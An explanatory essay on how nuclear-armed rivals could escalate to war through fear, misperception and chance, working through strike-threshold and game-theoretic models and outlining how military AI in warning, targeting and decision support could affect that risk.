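# Fear, Misperception and Chance in Crises Between Nuclear-Armed Rivals, and What AI Changes

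## How a nuclear war could begin without either side wanting it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They keep them mainly for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. People have long feared that two of these states could fight a nuclear war that neither government wanted. Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) identifies this fear as central to a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued that the likelihood of war depended heavily on the weapons themselves and on what each side expected of them. They wrote that the superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for attacks, find targets, advise commanders and steer weapons, and each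 of these uses could make such a war more or less likely.

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a limited conventional war over a strait. A's aircraft bomb three radars on B's coast so that A's bombers can pass safely. A's planners consider the radars ordinary air defences, but B also uses them to detect incoming missiles, and B's generals suspect that A is blinding them before a nuclear attack. B moves its mobile missile launchers from their garrisons into the forest, where they are harder to hit. A's satellites photograph the launchers moving, and A's analysts interpret this as preparation to fire. A few hours later, one of B's satellites detects a burst of heat near A's missile fields. The cause is a fire at a fuel depot, but A has destroyed the radars that could have shown B that no missiles were coming. B's leader has perhaps eight minutes to decide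 whether to launch B's missiles or wait and risk losing most of them on the ground.

Neither government in this story wants a nuclear war, and most of the steps look sensible to the person taking them. Much of the trouble comes from misperception, a wrong belief about what the other side intends, can do or has just done. Luck also matters, since nobody would have paid the depot fire much attention if it had happened a week earlier. The technical word for this element of chance is "stochastic", which just means "probabilistic". Stochastic escalation is escalation that happens with some probability during a crisis or war, without either side having decided on it. The term doesn't refer to an established theory or imply any particular cause.

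### The kinds of escalation

*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist in people's minds, so the two sides can disagree about whether anyone has crossed one. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles used in that conflict before, took the strike for a major escalation.

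Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage, send a signal or avoid defeat. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example. A state that is losing a conventional war may also deliberately use nuclear weapons to halt the other side's offensive.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately does something it thinks tolerable but that crosses a line the other side considers serious. A's bombing of the radars is one example. Another is the American-led advance through North Korea towards the Chinese border in 1950, which brought China into the Korean War. Mazarr and colleagues count it among the most consequential miscalculations of its kind in US history. No single day's advance looked like the decisive step. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because a government cannot be deterred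 from crossing a line it does not know exists. The injured side will usually presume that the other crossed the line on purpose. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, builds on the work of the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced such escalation to mutual fear, offensive military doctrine and the confusion of war.

Accidental escalation starts with a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically. Reducing this risk depends more on safe equipment, training and procedures than on understanding the enemy.

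A third party can also set two nuclear powers against each other, which theorists call catalytic escalation. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes how, in 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear power. Many Cold War writers thought catalytic war unworkable, but Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made it more plausible. The Pakistani case only partly supports him. A fabricated story did draw a public nuclear warning from a minister, but such a warning is much less serious than an order to the missile forces.

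These categories overlap in practice. In Johnson's own example, a third party disguises a cyberattack on a state's nuclear command system as the work of that state's rival, and the victim mistakes it for the start of a nuclear strike. In the invented crisis, B's launch would be deliberate but based on a false alarm, in a situation A had created inadvertently, so it would be unclear whether to count the resulting war as "accidental".

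The overlap is also a reason to doubt the best-known picture of escalation, strategist Herman Kahn's 44-rung ladder from 1965. The ladder implies that both sides see the same rungs and climb them on purpose. Mazarr and colleagues repeat an older objection, that "you cannot fall up a ladder", and prefer to speak of managing escalation, not controlling it.

### Why a state might strike out of fear

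B's leader would have less reason to hurry if B's missiles could survive an attack. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability, and states seek it mainly through submarines, which are hard to find, and mobile launchers. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability by targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The better A becomes at counterforce, the more B stands to lose by waiting. Strategists call the difference between the outcomes of striking first and being struck first the first-strike advantage. If it is large enough, a frightened government will prefer to strike first when the probability of an imminent attack exceeds some level, called the strike threshold.

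Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side feels this pressure, even in a severe crisis. Horowitz (2026), who uses the broader term "strategic stability" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that war is still possible under this condition, but should occur only if at least one side has decided that it must fight. Governments do not always want such stability, however, because a state that hopes to extract concessions by raising its rival's sense of risk needs the danger to be real. Gavin notes that Schelling, at about the time he was arguing for stability, sent President Kennedy a memorandum on Berlin that recommended using nuclear weapons, if the crisis reached that point, to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk.

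A state makes a preemptive strike because it believes the other side is about to attack, and a preventive strike because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Israel feared a future Iraqi bomb rather than an imminent attack. If B had fired as soon as it lost its radars, its strike would have been preemptive. A launch after the satellite alarm is harder to classify, because B would believe it was retaliating even though A had fired nothing. Reassurance about the next few hours can calm a state that is considering preemption, but not one that expects to be helpless in ten years.

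Fear of this kind can grow without hostile intent on either side. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a security dilemma in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. As Johnson explains, the dilemma is sharper when attacking is easier than defending, and when outsiders cannot tell a defensive weapon or movement from an offensive one. B's missile crews, for example, drive their launchers into the forest in the same way whether they mean to hide or to fire. Mazarr and colleagues raise a similar question about the United States and China. If the United States moved aircraft in a crisis from exposed bases near China to safer ones in the central Pacific, analysts could say only with limited confidence whether Chinese leaders would see preparation for war or an effort to calm things down.

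### Warning and the decision to launch

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures that warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars later detect the missile itself. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe the US requirement that two different sources confirm an incoming missile before any retaliatory launch. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. It guards against false alarms because a fault that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time.

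A warning team in Colorado has three minutes to judge whether an alarm is real, according to a 2017 Ideastream Public Media broadcast with Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer in Montana in the 1970s. If the alarm seems genuine, the US president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior officers, who describe the attack and the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. He can choose from prepared plans in a satchel that an aide always carries near him. He then identifies himself with codes and sends the order to the Pentagon and to the command that runs the nuclear forces.

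Long-range missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the US coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after allowing time to detect and assess the attack and to transmit an order, the president would have less than ten of those 30 minutes to take in the information and decide. A missile that arrived in 15 minutes would leave even less time, perhaps none.

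Critics and defenders of the American posture disagree about how much those minutes matter. Critics say that the option to launch on warning, combined with one person's authority to order it, most invites miscalculation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* summarizes the defenders' reply that US forces can survive an attack and that nothing requires the president to launch. The Congressional Research Service adds that bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and that submarine-based missiles might survive. This is a good argument that a president could wait, but it does not settle what a president would do after receiving a warning, and some warnings during the Cold War were false. The argument also depends on having a large and varied arsenal, so it is weaker for a state that keeps most of its missiles where an enemy could hit them.

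Nuclear states differ in how quickly they can launch and who can authorise it. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, list Russia and the United States among the states that can launch within minutes on warning of an attack. France has no policy of launching on warning, and China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China may also require a collective body to authorise nuclear use, while in France, Russia and the United States one leader decides. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would arrive sooner.

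According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably moved closer in 2024 to a capability like launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and China has likely loaded more than 100 missile silos that could take part in a rapid response. These are a rival's estimates, and the report states them tentatively. It is even less certain whether China insists on two independent sensors. Richter and Tom think it probably does not, but they infer this from technical journals and doctrinal texts and admit that no outsider can be very sure.

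### Where AI enters

Most current military AI uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Four uses of military AI are relevant to nuclear risk.

The first is warning and surveillance. Software that recognises a missile launch faster could give a leader more time to think. Horowitz points out that it would have to learn from simulated attacks, because no large collection of real ones exists. Much the same technology is used to find targets. Software can combine images and signals from satellites, drones and undersea sensors to track mobile launchers or missile submarines, which second-strike capability depends on.

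Decision-support systems help a human decide by gathering, ranking or interpreting information, or by proposing options. SIPRI divides them into systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what will happen next and systems that recommend an action. Users of all three can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Autonomous weapons carry out some or all of a mission without an operator steering them. Most are conventional drones and missiles. Russia's Poseidon, an underwater drone, would carry a nuclear weapon, though Horowitz reports disagreement about how close it is to deployment.

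An AI system can affect the risk of nuclear war without controlling any nuclear weapons. Conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, radars, launchers and command posts, which specialists call entanglement. In the invented crisis, a targeting program could have put the three radars on A's list without flagging their second purpose, and an analysis tool could have labelled B's dispersing launchers as preparing to fire. A good classifier might equally have identified the depot fire correctly.

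### What the evidence can show

The United States is the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, in August 1945, against an enemy that had none. Two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so nobody can count how often crises lead to one. RAND researchers who studied three past confrontations between nuclear-armed major powers warn, in a summary reproduced by OODA Loop, that their cases are not a comprehensive sample of the ways such a conflict could go. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that escalation risk cannot be reduced to a single number, and offer a checklist of 15 factors instead. There is even less evidence about AI, and Horowitz thinks its use in nuclear systems is too new for anyone to assess its effect on stability empirically.

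Researchers therefore work with indirect evidence. Formal models can prove that a result follows from its assumptions, for instance that two states that both prefer peace may still attack each other out of fear. They cannot establish that real leaders weigh risks as they do in the equations, and their numerical inputs are often guesses. Technical and structural analysis can identify physical limits, such as how long a missile flies or how many launchers a sensor network could follow at once, but not what a leader would believe about those limits during a crisis.

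Past crises, in which real leaders were under real pressure, show that false alarms and misreadings happen, and sometimes how people caught them. But every crisis on record ended without nuclear war, and where several things might have prevented it, historians can disagree for decades about which one did. Experiments with people make causes easier to identify, because a researcher can give otherwise identical groups different information and compare their responses. However, the participants are rarely heads of government, and their decisions put no lives at risk.

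Researchers can easily repeat simulations with language models, the kind of AI that produces text, hundreds of times. These simulations show how a particular model behaves under particular instructions, which is useful if an army plans to consult one. They are poor evidence about human leaders, and their results go out of date quickly as new models replace old ones. Recent wars and AI systems already in service show most directly what happens in practice. But there are few cases, governments keep much of the detail secret, and no one can rerun a war without the AI to see whether it would have gone differently.

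## Models of fear and the incentive to strike first

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer that the burglar simply leave. Even so, either may shoot because he expects the other to, or because he suspects that the other expects him to shoot. The economist Thomas Schelling saw the same problem in two nuclear powers that each feared a surprise attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could amplify each other even between rational players who understood their situation. The answer depends on how likely an attack must seem before shooting first makes sense, and whether two people's fears can push each other past that point.

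### The strike threshold

In the invented crisis over the strait, B's leader must either launch or wait. Let F be B's loss if B strikes first and S its larger loss if A strikes first, and count peace as a loss of zero. Striking costs F whatever A had in mind. Waiting costs nothing if A has no plan to attack and S if it does, so a leader who puts the probability of an attack at p expects to lose pS on average by waiting. Striking has the smaller expected loss when pS is greater than F, which means when

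p > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 60, B strikes once its leader thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If better counterforce weapons let B destroy most of A's missiles on the ground, F might fall to 20, and B would strike once its leader thought an attack was more than 20% likely. The numbers in this and the other worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured F or S for a real crisis.

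The threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses, while the first-strike advantage is the difference between them. With losses of 60 and 100, the advantage is 40 and the threshold is 60%. With losses of 960 and 1,000, the advantage is still 40, but the threshold is 96%. An advantage of a given size therefore creates less pressure to strike first when war would be ruinous either way.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). In his version, if a country expects to lose N even without nuclear war, the threshold becomes (F − N)/(S − N). Suppose B is losing a conventional war and N is 40. With F at 60 and S at 100, its threshold drops from 60% to 33%. Once N reaches 60, the threshold falls to zero, and B has nothing to lose by striking first even if it doesn't fear an attack. A country that inflicts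 a heavy conventional defeat on its enemy can therefore make that enemy more willing to launch a nuclear strike. Ellsberg listed other pressures that could also push a government toward striking, including lost allies, failures in the wider political contest and uprisings at home.

Ellsberg used the threshold to compare weapons. Submarines, bombers kept in the air and mobile or hardened missiles make retaliation more certain without adding much to a first strike. They raise the enemy's F relative to its S, which raises its threshold. If striking first becomes no better than being struck first, the threshold reaches 100%, and even a government certain that it will be attacked gains nothing by striking first.

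He contrasted these weapons with a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy most of those missiles in a surprise attack, so Soviet losses from striking first would hardly change. But the missiles would do great damage if the United States fired first. If they raised the Soviet F from 60 to 61 and S from 100 to 120, the Soviet threshold would fall from 60% to 51%. They would also make striking first more attractive to the United States, and Soviet leaders, knowing this, might think an American strike more likely. The deployment could therefore both lower the threshold and raise Soviet fear of an attack, even though a planner who counted only the extra retaliatory missiles would have judged it an improvement.

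*A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) classes Ellsberg's calculation as decision theory, not game theory, because the calculation takes the probability of attack as given. In reality, that probability jumps with each new warning, as Bayes' rule describes, and also depends on what the rival believes.

### What risk aversion does

The formula assumes that a leader cares only about average losses. Many people are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. One simple way to represent this is to square each loss, so that a loss of 100 counts four times as much as a loss of 50. The threshold for F = 60 and S = 100 then becomes 60²/100², or 36%.

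Risk aversion thus makes this leader quicker to strike, because waiting is the gamble. Striking brings a certain loss of 60, while waiting brings a loss of 100 if the rival attacks and nothing if it doesn't. At a 40% chance of attack, the average loss from waiting is only 40, yet the risk-averse leader accepts the loss of 60 to avoid any chance of losing 100.

A real first strike would be far from certain to succeed, however. Suppose it has an even chance of producing a loss of 10, because it destroys nearly all the enemy's missiles, or 100, because it fails. Suppose also that waiting and then being attacked would produce a certain loss of 90. Using average losses, the threshold is 55/90, or 61%. Using squared losses, it is 5,050/8,100, or 62%. Both choices are now gambles, and risk aversion makes almost no difference. If the loss from a failed strike were 120 instead of 100, squaring the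 losses would raise the threshold from 72% to 90%. A failed strike could well be worse than being attacked. For example, Ellsberg mentions a possible American policy of destroying Soviet cities if the Soviet Union struck first but sparing them if war began in any other way.

Risk aversion makes leaders more likely to strike first if they trust the strike to work, and less likely if they doubt it. A general who promises a predictable outcome can therefore make a risk-averse leader more likely to strike, even if the average outcome he promises is no better than before.

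The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed prospect theory in the 1970s, found instead that people facing losses often take risks in the hope of avoiding any loss at all. Weighing losses by their square root instead of their square roughly captures this. It raises the original threshold from 60% to 77%, because the leader gambles on the chance that no attack is coming. But the same taste for risk is dangerous in a leader who no longer believes in that chance. A leader sure of being attacked and losing 90 would prefer a first strike with an even chance of losing 10 or 180, although its average loss is 95. Only experiments can show which way of weighing losses better describes frightened people, and their choices also depend heavily on whether they think peace is still possible.

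### Peace that fear can break

So far only one side has been choosing. In a game, each player's best choice depends on what the other does, and two governments that both prefer peace can still end up at war. Suppose each side has the following payoffs, where higher is better.

| | The rival keeps the peace | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 10 | −5 |
| Attack | 8 | 0 |

If both sides keep the peace, each gets 10. A side that attacked instead would get only 8, so mutual peace is an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side wants to change alone. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 0 by attacking and −5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit if they doubt the others.

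A player who sees a 50% chance of being attacked can expect 2.5 from keeping the peace (the average of 10 and −5) and 4 from attacking (the average of 8 and 0), so that player attacks, although nobody in the game wants war. Attacking has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of being attacked is above 29%. If the payoff for being attacked rises from −5 to −1, as it might if a state hid its missiles better, keeping the peace is worth 4.5 at even odds, against 4 for attacking, and the break-even point rises to 67%. The reward for attacking a peaceful rival is unchanged, so peace becomes safer only because each side has less to fear from trusting the other.

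### Whether two fears multiply

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) tried to turn the burglar story into a game like this one. Each player gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A successful surprise attack gives the attacker 0.5 and the victim −0.5. To give the players a reason for fear, Schelling added a known chance that each would attack when it should not. A player might be irrational, secretly prefer war, or send off its forces by mistake.

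Schelling expected these chances to increase each other, but they did not. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, keeping the peace is worth 0.64 and deliberately attacking is worth 0.4. Both players know this, so neither has reason to fear a deliberate attack, and the risk from each side stays at 20%. If one player's chance rises to 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, foreseeing this, attacks too. With these payoffs, fear of the other side's fear adds no risk until one player's chance passes 50%, when both sides are certain to attack.

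Near that limit, a state can gain by giving up its ability to surprise its rival. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of attacking wrongly. If the state can catch the rival off guard, it will strike, the rival will anticipate the strike, and both will end up with a payoff of 0. If both sides can see that the state cannot achieve surprise, it does better to wait, the rival knows this, and each keeps some chance of peace. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

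This doesn't explain the burglar and the householder, whose alarm does seem to grow by degrees. Schelling's answer was that alarm grows gradually only if people become more likely to attack as their fear rises, rather than calculating and then either attacking or refraining. Nerves are the obvious example. The householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it and becomes more frightened, and his fright scares the householder further. A committee can behave the same way even if each member is calm. Its members have different thresholds for striking, so more of them vote for war as the danger grows, and whether they form a majority may depend on who happens to be in the room.

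Warning systems can also make two rivals increasingly likely to attack each other by mistake, even if their leaders are calm and face no pressure from voters. Any warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of birds for one. With the same equipment, a commander who requires less evidence before responding will miss fewer attacks but react to more false alarms. When one state seems more dangerous, its rival sensibly lowers its standard of evidence. The rival is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the first state a reason to lower its own standard, and so on.

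In the simplest case, this spiral may level off or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts. If each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every one-point rise in the other's, an initial one-point rise in A's chance grows to 1.33 points. If each reacts by 0.9 of a point, it grows to more than five points. If each fully matches the other's increases, nothing in the calculation stops the growth. Schelling therefore found his multiplier in rational players, but only once they had imperfect information and had to set a rule for acting on it.

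In Schelling's model, if two sides are equally likely to launch a deliberate sneak attack and can bargain only for identical warning systems, they would do best to agree on having none. Each system protects its owner but makes the other side less safe. Schelling recognised that this agreement would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can count radars but cannot see how much evidence a commander will demand in an emergency. He therefore thought it more practical for both sides to spend more on accurate systems, with the richer side perhaps paying for its rival's. But better equipment would not always help, because some improvements make the last few attacks harder to catch and can leave commanders accepting more false alarms than before.

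### When neither side knows the other's type

Schelling assumed that each player knew how likely the other was to attack without good reason. Governments rarely know this. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) gave each leader a private cost of acting aggressively, which might reflect conscience, domestic politics or the expected damage. The rival knows only the range this cost falls in. The trap is named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that if a few people enjoy conquest, everyone else has to be aggressive in self-defence.

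Suppose attacking a peaceful rival brings a gain of 1, while staying peaceful under attack brings a loss of 10. Each leader also suffers a penalty for attacking, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9. Leaders with penalties below 1 attack whatever they expect their rival to do, and there is an 11% chance that a given rival is one of them. All other leaders prefer mutual peace to attacking a peaceful rival.

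A leader with a cost of 1.5 would be peaceful if the rival were sure to be peaceful too. But attacking avoids an 11% chance of losing 10 and offers an 89% chance of gaining 1, which makes it worth 2, more than this leader's cost. So every leader with a cost below 2 attacks. This doubles the chance of meeting an attacker to 22%, which makes attacking worth 3, so leaders with costs up to 3 attack as well. Each further round of reasoning adds leaders with higher costs, until even the most peaceful leader attacks. The only equilibrium is certain war, although 89% of leaders would have kept the peace with a rival they trusted.

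The spiral can stop if some leaders would refuse to attack even when sure of being attacked. If costs range from 0 to 18, leaders with a cost above 10 would refuse. The chance that a leader attacks out of greed is then 5.6%, and fear raises the total chance of attacking to only 11%. Survivable missiles could produce such leaders without changing anyone's character, since a government that can retaliate in full after an attack may see no point in striking first. Such a government has a threshold of 100% in Ellsberg's terms. How far fear spreads in the model therefore depends less on the number of aggressors than on whether any leaders are secure enough not to attack.

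A simple promise of peace proves little, because every leader, even the greediest, wants the rival to be peaceful. But Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which costless messages almost remove the danger, provided that the gain from surprise is small. In this equilibrium, the most peaceful and the most aggressive leaders send a friendly message, while moderately tough leaders send a hostile one. The moderately tough leaders care most about knowing what the rival will do, and sending a hostile message removes that uncertainty. If both sides send one, each learns that the other is not a committed aggressor, and both hold back. If only one side does, both attack. If both send friendly messages, there is still a small risk that one is an aggressor, but neither is moderately tough, so the spiral cannot start and peaceful leaders can trust each other. Governments would probably struggle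 to manage anything this intricate in eight minutes, but the model shows that words can carry information between enemies even when nothing enforces them.

According to Baliga and Sjöström, a third party who wants a war can make one more likely with a provocative act or message that makes each side more fearful. Their example is the politician Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped set off the Palestinian uprising known as the Second Intifada. The model gives a reason why catalytic escalation could work even when both governments want peace.

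The First World War is the usual historical example of such a spiral. Austria, Russia and Germany mobilised or attacked in 1914 partly because each feared the consequences of delay. In *Causes of War* (2024), Baliga and Sjöström also note the view that Germany had aggressive aims from the start. Gavin writes that most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political choices, and that Schelling's generation relied on a distorted reading of 1914. He adds that true surprise attacks, unconnected to an existing political dispute, are extremely rare. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 surprised American commanders tactically, but both governments had known for months that war was likely.

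Gavin's criticism is good evidence against treating fear of attack as the main cause of past wars. It is weaker against using the models to describe what might happen late in a nuclear crisis, after a political dispute has put both sides' forces on high alert, because none of the wars he discusses began between two states that could each destroy the other within the hour. Governments also did not learn to behave this way from the equations. O'Neill found hardly any serious game models of international strategy from before the later 1960s, and by then strategists had already settled their main ideas about nuclear weapons.

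### Greed, fear and the effect of weapons

Fear and greed can both cause an attack, and a new weapon may weaken one motive while strengthening the other. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) measure each motive by what a state gains from attacking instead of staying peaceful. The predatory motive is the gain when the rival is peaceful, and the preemptive motive is the gain when the rival attacks. In the game with payoffs of 10, 8, −5 and 0, the predatory motive is 8 − 10 = −2, so greed gives no reason for war. The preemptive motive is 0 − (−5) = 5.

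In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack, and the payoff for peace is the value of having it last. When both sides know every payoff exactly, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last if that motive is not positive. They then let each side form its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A leader whose estimate is near the borderline between peace and attack cannot tell which side of it the rival's estimate is on, and so must take the possibility of attack seriously. Between equal rivals, peace now lasts only if the two motives add up to less than zero. The sum is 3 in the original game, so peace fails, but replacing the payoff of −5 with −1 lowers the sum to −1, which is enough for peace to last.

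This is the same test as asking what a player would do if the other side were as likely to attack as not. The model adds a reason for using even odds. The result holds even as the errors shrink toward zero, so better intelligence does not remove the problem unless each side is also sure of what the other knows.

More weapons on both sides make every kind of war worse. This always weakens the predatory motive, which is the usual argument for deterrence. The effect on the preemptive motive depends on who suffers most from the extra destruction. Three invented levels of armament illustrate this, with lasting peace worth 10 in all three.

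| Weapons on both sides | Attack a peaceful rival | Both attack | Suffer a surprise attack | Predatory plus preemptive motive | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 0 | −1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | holds |
| More | 7 | −3 | −12 | −3 + 9 = 6 | fails |
| Very many | −95 | −100 | −101 | −105 + 1 = −104 | holds |

In the middle row, attacking has become less rewarding, but suffering a surprise attack has become so much worse that the fear of one outweighs the weaker temptation to attack. In the bottom row, it hardly matters who strikes first. Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer this as a reason nuclear weapons may have helped keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

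The reassuring part of this result depends on the assumption that, as arsenals grow, the difference between suffering a surprise attack and fighting from the start shrinks to its smallest possible value. That is reasonable if both sides can retaliate after any attack, but it fails if a large arsenal comes with the accuracy and surveillance to destroy the other side's weapons in their bases. Two such states would be back in the middle row, with far more at stake. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call weapons "disruptive" if they hurt the victim of a first strike much more than the attacker, and find that adding more of them makes war more likely.

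Their model also casts doubt on the idea that equal forces are the safest. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker side gains little by launching one. Both therefore have less reason to preempt, and peace may last between unequal rivals where equal ones would fight. The weaker side must still keep enough weapons that attacking it would not be worthwhile. This is hard for a small nuclear power facing a large one, because the stronger side might use its advantage in counterforce to destroy those weapons.

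A similar argument applies to outsiders who promise to stop a war. If greed were the only motive for attacking, a promise to intervene after some delay would encourage aggression by shortening the punishment that follows. When fear is also a motive, the promise can help keep the peace because it limits what the victim of a surprise attack could lose. This works best where the victim's position would otherwise get steadily worse. It seems unlikely to help in a nuclear exchange, where most of the damage would come before anyone could intervene.

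### When hostility provokes and when it deters

In all these games, a player who expects hostility becomes more hostile. Economists call such choices strategic complements. In the game of chicken, by contrast, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, so a driver who is sure that the other will keep going straight will want to swerve. These choices are strategic substitutes, and players act aggressively when they are confident that the other side will give way.

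In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) asked what determines which game two states are playing. In their model, each side can try to seize more of a disputed territory. If both try, they fight, but if only one does, the other can concede or fight. A first-mover advantage raises the challenger's chance of winning when the other side resists.

A larger advantage from moving first has two opposing effects. A state loses more by staying passive when its rival moves, which encourages it to answer hostility with hostility. It also gains more by challenging a passive rival, which tempts it to move against a *peaceful* one. Baliga and Sjöström assume that each additional piece of territory is worth a little less than the last, so losing some hurts more than gaining the same amount pleases. Under this assumption, the first effect is stronger as long as the advantage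 of moving first is large and the harm from conflict is small, and each state's hostility then encourages the other's. When conflict would be very harmful, the game becomes chicken.

This fits the view of the Cold War as a series of chicken games over places such as Berlin. It also explains why the prospect of a more destructive war can make a crisis more likely. The more one side dreads war, the more it will concede, and the more tempted its rival will be to present it with a fait accompli.

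Baliga and Sjöström warn in a footnote that nuclear states are not necessarily safe from spirals of fear just because nuclear war would be so destructive. Their result assumes that a state which stays passive can always avoid war by conceding. If states instead fear a surprise attack that leads straight to war, the combination of highly destructive conflict and a large first-mover advantage can make each side's hostility provoke more from the other.

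A single crisis can contain both games. When A sends ships into the strait, it may be betting that B will back down. When A bombs B's radars and B moves its launchers, each begins to worry about an attack that no concession could prevent. A show of resolve that would have made B back down earlier may now make it fire. A government can't use the model to tell when one game has given way to the other, and the two sides may disagree about it.

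The fear of nuclear attack may also stop a crisis from starting. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, modelled two states whose incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. He found that nuclear instability, meaning that at least one side has an incentive to strike first, dramatically lowers the probability of conventional war, because states avoid small wars that could become enormous ones. The total risk of nuclear war is the chance that a conventional war starts multiplied by the chance that it turns nuclear. If those chances are 10% and 5%, the risk is 0.5%. If instability cuts the first to 2% and raises the second to 20%, the risk falls to 0.4%, but if it raises the second to 30%, the risk rises to 0.6%. A change that makes crises more dangerous could therefore leave the world slightly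 safer or less safe, depending on how much it changes each probability, which nobody knows.

### Powell's objection

Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, disputed the belief that a first-strike advantage is dangerous in itself by constructing games that have such an advantage and are nevertheless completely stable. Much of the worry about crisis stability starts from that belief. The argument is that a state that thinks war likely enough will see a first strike as the least bad choice, even if retaliation would be terrible. In *Stability and the lack of control* (2009), a chapter of a book that first appeared in 1990, Powell describes a large class of games with first-strike advantages in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero.

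A version of Schelling's game in which the players take turns shows how this can happen. Suppose that both sides prefer peace, both know this, and neither can launch by mistake. The player with the last turn has nothing left to fear, so it does not attack. The player before it can foresee this and has no reason to attack either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Striking first still offers an advantage, but neither side ever has reason to believe the other will do it. The strike threshold F/S can be as low as 20% without doing harm if p stays at zero.

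A frightened state may have a third option besides striking and waiting. Suppose B can end the danger by giving up the strait at a cost of 30, with F at 60 and S at 100. Waiting is best while the chance of attack is below 30%, and conceding is best above it. Striking is never best, since it costs twice as much as conceding. This assumes that the concession would end the danger. If B expects A to attack anyway, or thinks A will take the concession as weakness and demand the rest, B is left with striking or waiting.

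Powell concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, when stability depends on a combination of factors. This is a strong objection to any claim that a weapon makes war likely merely because it rewards the side that fires first. Anyone making that claim also needs to explain why a government would come to believe that an attack was imminent. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, lend support to this objection. They solved two versions of an escalation model and found that the solution could change from restraint to preemption depending on the structure of the game and the values placed on the outcomes.

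Powell assumes that there are only two nuclear superpowers, but the same reasoning extends to more. With M powers, he shows that a crisis remains completely stable if the strike threshold is above (M − 1)/M, which is about 67% for three powers and 80% for five. With F = 60 and S = 100, a three-sided crisis would not meet this condition. That would not make war certain or even likely, but the proof would no longer rule it out.

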